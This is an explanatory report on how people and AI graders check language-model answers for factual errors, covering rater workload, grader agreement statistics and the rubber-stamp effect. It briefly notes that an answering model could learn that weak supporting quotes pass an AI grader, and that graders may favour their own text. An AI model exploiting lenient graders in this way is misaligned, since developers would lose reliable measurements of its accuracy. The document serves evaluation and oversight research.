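A Sparrow rater who saw four replies had to answer ten questions: whether the AI should search, two questions about each reply, and which reply was best. Sparrow's training data included 32,405 comparisons with four replies, which alone could have required about 324,000 answers. Many were quick yes-or-no judgements, but each required the rater to look at a reply again, and half the replies came with evidence to read.

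All of Sparrow's raters had a degree, and about a third had a postgraduate one. Requirements like this shrink the pool of available raters and may raise the price of hiring them. Neither project tested whether people without degrees would have done worse.

Sparrow's developers had a policy of paying at least the living wage where each rater lived, and an independent ethics committee reviewed the pay. The developers also surveyed raters about their well-being. Raters who tried to provoke the system into breaking rules about harmful content reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful language in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). Raters who read and judged such conversations reported this in 13 of 209 (6.2%).

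Raters could skip sensitive topics without penalty, but those judging a finished conversation had to read it before deciding, so they might already have seen the harmful text. One rater said that just being asked to consider a topic could be distressing.

These surveys measured the effect of harmful language, not the strain of checking facts. They asked raters to compare the task with similar ones that contained no harmful language, so a rater who found all of them exhausting could truthfully answer "about the same". To find out whether checking tires raters, a developer would need to ask them directly and test whether they miss more known errors late in a session.

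### Extra minutes per additional error caught

Total hours don't show whether a slower procedure is efficient, because that depends on how many more errors it catches. Suppose checking adds $t$ minutes per answer, a share $e$ of the answers are wrong, and the hit rate rises by $\Delta h$. Then:

$$\text{extra minutes per additional error caught} = \frac{t}{e \times \Delta h}$$

For example, suppose that checking adds 3 minutes per answer, that 20% of answers are wrong, and that checking raises the share of wrong answers that raters catch from 60% to 75%. For 100 answers, checking takes an extra 300 minutes, and raters catch 15 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12. Each additional error caught takes 100 minutes of checking, which costs about $33 at $20 an hour.

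These inputs are invented, but three minutes is plausible because people in the experiment by Si and colleagues took 2.5 minutes per claim when they had ten passages to read. For WebGPT, if the full procedure for comparing two answers took 19 minutes and the short one took 9, the full one would add 5 minutes per answer. With the same error rate and hit rates, catching each additional error would then take 167 minutes.

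The cost rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Additional errors caught per 100 answers | Extra minutes per additional error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 40 |
| 20% | 3 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 200 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 2,000 |

At a 1% error rate, finding one more error takes over 33 hours. As models improve, checking therefore finds fewer additional errors per hour, even if the raters are as good as before. The table's figures also depend on the gain in hit rate staying at 15 points, and it could be smaller if the remaining errors are subtler. With 5% of answers wrong and a gain of only 5 points, finding each additional error would take 20 hours.

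The gain in hit rate is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. A developer can time raters easily and estimate the error rate from a carefully checked sample, but measuring the gain takes a controlled experiment on answers whose errors are already known.

### Adding the cost of false alarms

A procedure that encourages suspicion may also lead raters to flag more correct answers. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises by $\Delta f$, and a second rater needs $k$ minutes to clear each false alarm. The cost becomes:

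$$\text{extra minutes per additional error caught} = \frac{t + k(1-e)\Delta f}{e \times \Delta h}$$

Suppose the false-alarm rate in the earlier example rises from 10% to 15% and each review takes 10 minutes. Raters then wrongly flag four more of the 80 correct answers (out of 100), which adds 40 minutes of review. Catching each of the three additional errors now takes about 113 minutes. The reviewer can't tell which flags are false, so she also spends 10 minutes on each of the three real errors, which raises the time per error to about 123 minutes.

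Reviewers face more false alarms for each error they catch when errors are rare. For the same increases in hit rate and false-alarm rate, each additional error caught brings about 1.3 extra false alarms when 20% of answers are wrong, and about 33 when 1% are wrong. A reviewer who keeps finding that flagged answers are correct may also start clearing them too quickly.

Leaving the flags unreviewed saves the review time, but the false alarms go into the data. In this example, raters would catch three more wrong answers but also flag four more correct ones, so overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 83%. Accuracy would improve only if the false-alarm rate rose by less than 3.75 percentage points, or by less than about 0.15 points if only 1% of answers were wrong.

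Evidence can also reduce false alarms by confirming true claims that the rater would otherwise have doubted. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 5% and a reviewer would have checked every flag, avoiding those reviews would cut the time from 100 minutes to about 87, not counting time spent reviewing real errors.

### Checking only some of the claims

Developers can save time by having raters check a random sample of claims. How well this works depends on whether they want to measure a model or catch its individual mistakes.

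Suppose a test set has 200 answers with six claims each, and 80% of the claims are supported. Checking all 1,200 claims gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points at 90% confidence. Checking three random claims from each answer halves the work and widens the margin only to about 2.7 points. These figures assume the claims are independent, but claims in the same answer often rely on the same source and so tend to fail together. When they do, checking the other three claims in each answer adds even less information.

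Random selection is much less useful for catching errors. If one of an answer's six claims is false, a rater who checks three at random has a 50% chance of checking the false one. Checking half the claims halves both the time spent and the number of errors caught, so each error takes as long to find as before, and half of the errors stay in the data. In a comparison, the rater may prefer the answer with the false claim because the three claims she checked were all true.

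Requiring the full procedure for one comparison in ten, as WebGPT did, has the same limits. About 2,150 fully marked comparisons would be plenty for estimating how often the model made unsupported claims, but they couldn't be used to find or correct unsupported claims in the other nine-tenths of the data.

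## How much of the checking can AI tools do?

An AI tool can check every answer when people have time to check only a sample. It can split each answer into claims, search the web for evidence and reach a verdict. In some tests, those verdicts matched the reference labels more often than people's did.

But people wrote many of the reference labels, and people miss errors. When researchers used AI suggestions to recheck 500 summaries that people had marked as error-free, they found errors in 128. So when a tool disagrees with a human label, the tool may be right, which makes these tools' accuracy hard to measure.

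### An AI rater that can search and run code

An AI rater is a language model that does a rater's job, such as choosing the better of two answers. Like people, AI raters struggle with long factual answers, advanced code and maths. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave AI raters tools for these cases. Their system works in three steps:

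1. A language model answers set questions about each of the two answers, such as whether running code might help. Its replies determine which tools to use.
2. The system runs those tools. One checks facts on the web, one runs code and can write extra tests for it, and one uses code to check calculations.
3. A language model reads the question, both answers and the tools' results, then explains its reasoning and picks a winner.

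If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary AI rater. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, it falls back half the time, at random.

The fact-checking tool first splits an answer into individual claims. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, turning "He was 25" into "George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out." Finally, it searches the web and has a language model decide whether the results support the claim.

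These steps come from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 to score single answers. SAFE also checked whether each claim was relevant. Findeis and colleagues dropped that step because they wanted every false claim to be visible when the system compared two answers. They note that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert human raters.

### Where the tools helped

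This table shows how often AI raters picked the right answer, with and without the tools. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and ordinary AI rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

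For the factual test, the researchers had a model write two answers to each question, then put errors into one of them. Three people compared the same pairs. They judged 18% of the comparisons to be ties and picked the right answer in 76.8% of the rest. If ties counted as half right, as in WebGPT, they would score about 72%.

Most of the gain on this test came from a better prompt. The detailed prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer before comparing the other two, raised agreement from 63% to 78%, and the tools then added only two points. The reference labels may also understate how well the tools did, because the model that wrote the answers could have made mistakes, and a tool that caught one in the "correct" answer might have been marked wrong.

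The tools helped much more with programming. Without them, AI raters chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all the incorrect programs, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI raters may prefer text that resembles their own. Running the programs let the raters judge by results as well as style.

Results for maths were mixed. On 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the tool-using raters scored around 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools scored higher. On a different set of maths problems, the tool-using raters did better.

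Tools can also make an AI rater worse. On simple programming tasks, where ordinary GPT-4-class raters already scored above 97%, adding tools reduced agreement by up to 9%. On general chat and safety questions, the loss was under 2%, partly because the system fell back on the ordinary rater 74% of the time. Findeis and colleagues reviewed 30 of the system's mistakes. In 9, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was the one refusing an unsafe request. In 18, the AI rater was wrong with or without tools.

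All these AI raters used models from 2024 or earlier, so raters built on current models may need less help. The results are still a reason to test a tool on each kind of task before relying on it.

### OpenAI's web-enabled graders

OpenAI uses a similar method to measure how often its own models make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader, a language model with web access, which extracts the claims from ChatGPT's answers and looks for major and minor errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives these results:

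| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is a useful check because a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. The fast version of GPT-5 made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, which may explain part of the fall in answers with a major error but can't explain the fall in the share of claims that were wrong.

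To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

People in this test judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the test could not detect false claims that the grader failed to extract.

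The 75% agreement is also hard to relate to the error rates in the table. The grader flags about 13% of typical GPT-4o claims. For people to disagree with it on 25% of such claims, they would have to flag at least another 12%, even if they rejected all of its flags. The card doesn't describe the test sample, but that much disagreement is unlikely on typical claims, so the sample probably had more errors or more difficult claims than usual.

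For questions from two public tests, OpenAI used o3 as the grader. One run of o3 listed all the relevant claims in an answer. Other runs took these claims in batches of ten, searched the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, the thinking version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, a larger gap than on ChatGPT conversations. But o3 was grading its own answers as well as GPT-5's. If it missed more errors in its own, the true gap would be larger.

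### Graders in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

The web-enabled grader was still in use a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update to ChatGPT, applies it to three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. As measured by the grader, the larger of the two new models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the previous one on all three sets. The section on hallucinations doesn't report a new human check, although the prompts now included specialist questions that an ordinary rater might struggle to judge.

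Two other cards use errors that people have already found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) test new models on conversations that users had flagged as containing a mistake. They measure whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor and was much less likely to repeat the reported one. GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol on both measures.

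Checking for a repeated error should be easier than finding a new one, because a person has already said what is wrong and the grader only has to look for it. But users can report only the errors they notice, so a plausible, confidently stated mistake that fools everyone never enters the test. Some reported errors may also be mistaken reports of correct answers.

AI judges have particular trouble with rare faults. In a forecast of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT, OpenAI notes that fabricated facts were very rare and that the AI judge for them has lower precision, meaning that a larger share of its flags are wrong. Suppose 10 in 100,000 answers contain a fabrication, and a judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other answers. About 100 of its 110 flags will be false. A small change in the number of flags is then weak evidence of a change in the number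 of fabrications.

### What agreement with people can prove

If people's labels are sometimes wrong, even a perfect grader will disagree with them. Suppose people judge a share $h$ of yes-or-no claims correctly, the grader judges a share $g$ correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = gh + (1-g)(1-h)$$

The same 75% agreement rate can then mean very different things:

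| People's accuracy | Grader's accuracy if they agree on 75% of claims |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 100% |

The formula also works with the labels swapped, so the agreement rate can't show whether the grader or the people are more accurate. Shared mistakes would also inflate the agreement rate, as they would with two human raters.

Inspecting the disagreements, as OpenAI did, can show whether the grader or the people are more accurate. Suppose the two agree on 75 of 100 claims, and an inspector sides with the grader on 18 of the other 25 and with the people on 7. The grader was then right on 11 more claims than the people were. The 75 claims they agreed on don't affect this difference, because on each one they were either both right or both wrong.

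But the inspection doesn't show how accurate the grader is. If the grader and the people were right about all 75 claims they agreed on, the grader's accuracy is 93%. If they were both wrong about 10 of them, it is 83%. To find out, the inspector also has to check a sample of those claims. It would also help to hide which verdict came from the grader, because an inspector may be inclined to trust a verdict that comes with web sources and a fluent explanation.

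### Finding errors that people had missed

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, measured how incomplete one set of human labels was. They started with 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, a 2023 dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. An error here is anything the source text doesn't support, even if it is true. People had found errors in 1,150 summaries and none in the other 500.

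The researchers first turned the explanations into a list of 1,627 separate errors, leaving out summaries that were almost entirely made up. They then asked GPT-4o to list every possible error, even if that meant many false suggestions, and checked its suggestions themselves. This raised the total by 31%, to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that people had marked as consistent with the source, 128 contained errors.

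In a test on 150 examples, two reviewers working independently each seem to have rejected more than a quarter of GPT-4o's suggestions. They agreed 87.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa corrects for chance, and the two figures together put the agreement expected by chance at about 54%. It would have been close to 100% if both reviewers had approved nearly everything.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether some suggestions were right, so they dropped the 181 summaries affected. One summary said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had "left" the International Space Station, but the source said only that "the time came for his departure". Another called an accident "serious" when the source said that the injured needed hospital treatment.

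The 31% increase doesn't measure how much better the AI was than people. The original raters wrote their explanations to help correct the summaries, so they had less need to list every error, and no second group of experts checked the same summaries without GPT-4o's suggestions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues expected that more human checking would find few new errors, but they didn't test this. The new list is probably incomplete too, since it leaves out any error that both GPT-4o and the people missed.

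### How AI does without a reviewer

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also used the corrected labels to test how well four models from 2024 found errors on their own. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, but 34% of the errors it reported were false.

The errors the models missed most often were true details that the source didn't contain. If a source mentioned protests without saying where they took place, and the summary correctly added "in London", a model would often fail to flag it. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, for example by naming another British city, the models detected 88.1% of the errors. The models seem to have judged the true details using information from their training, although their instructions were to use only the source.

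Developers should be careful when using an AI grader to check whether a quote supports an answer. The grader may pass a claim because it is true, even if the quote is weak, and the answering model could then learn that weak quotes are good enough.

The models raised false alarms for other reasons, often because they failed to see that a fact followed from the source or because they reported omissions from the summary as errors. They were better at telling faulty summaries from sound ones when they had to list every error than when they only had to say whether the summary contained any.

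### When people approve whatever the AI proposes

Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's list themselves, knowing it would contain many false suggestions. A paid rater with a quota and a tool that is usually right has much less reason to look closely.

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion tend to anchor on it, especially under time pressure. Dietz calls this the rubber-stamp effect in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The raters who followed wrong verdicts in the experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Si and colleagues behaved similarly.

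Rubber-stamping is also hard to detect from the records. If an AI tool is right about 95 of 100 claims and a rater approves all 100 verdicts, the records will show that a person reviewed every claim and always agreed with the tool. That looks like excellent validation, even though five of the verdicts are wrong. Agreement is useful evidence only if the person judged the claims before seeing the verdicts, as in OpenAI's check of its grader.

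Dietz points out that even trained experts get tired, judge inconsistently and miss details, so having people work without AI isn't a complete solution. She proposes having the person judge first and using AI for narrower tasks. In her prototype, an expert reads answers in random order, without system names, and highlights or writes down the important information. For a question about avocados, the expert might note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".

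A language model then turns the note into a standard question, which the expert can edit, and searches all the other answers for passages that address it. The expert sees the matching passages before deciding whether to keep the question. She also labels each point as something an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid.

Dietz's design keeps the AI from deciding what counts as a good answer. Dietz describes a prototype but reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether experts make better judgements with it. The design is better suited to checking whether an answer covers the right points than to finding new falsehoods, because the AI has nothing to match a false claim against unless an expert has listed it as something to avoid.

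A developer can test whether raters are rubber-stamping an AI tool's suggestions by planting wrong ones among them. If a rater approves 40 of 50 planted mistakes, her approval of the other suggestions is very weak evidence that they are correct.

### Checks that still need a person

People still have to decide what counts as an error. The Hadfield summary is hard to label because the rule is unclear, and a better search wouldn't help. Once someone has decided whether "the time came for his departure" means that he left, an AI tool can apply that decision to thousands of summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped about 11% of their summaries because of questions like this, but a developer grading real answers can't leave out the ones that raise such questions.

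Someone also has to judge whether the sources are reliable. The fact-checking tool built by Findeis and colleagues leaves this to the language model that reads the search results, with no separate check on whether the pages are right. A tool like this could accept "He was 26" because of one mistaken fan page. Findeis and colleagues also tested mainly on pairs where experts agree which answer is better, so their results provide little evidence about contested questions. They recommend using AI raters to complement human judgement rather than replace it.

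Developers need to test a grader of specialist answers, such as medical or legal ones, against reviewers who know the subject. If an ordinary rater disagrees with the grader about a drug interaction, the developer learns little about which of them is wrong.

Finally, people need to check some of the claims the tool has passed, including those it passed with high confidence. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker made more than half of its mistakes on sentences where its confidence was high. People who reviewed only the low-confidence sentences would have missed those mistakes.

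A reviewer can estimate an upper limit on the tool's error rate by checking a random sample of the claims it passed. If 1% of those claims were wrong, she would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300. A clean sample of that size is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided she notices every error. If she catches only 60% of them, the same result supports a limit of about 1.7%. She should also draw some claims directly from the original answers, because the tool's list leaves out any it failed to extract.
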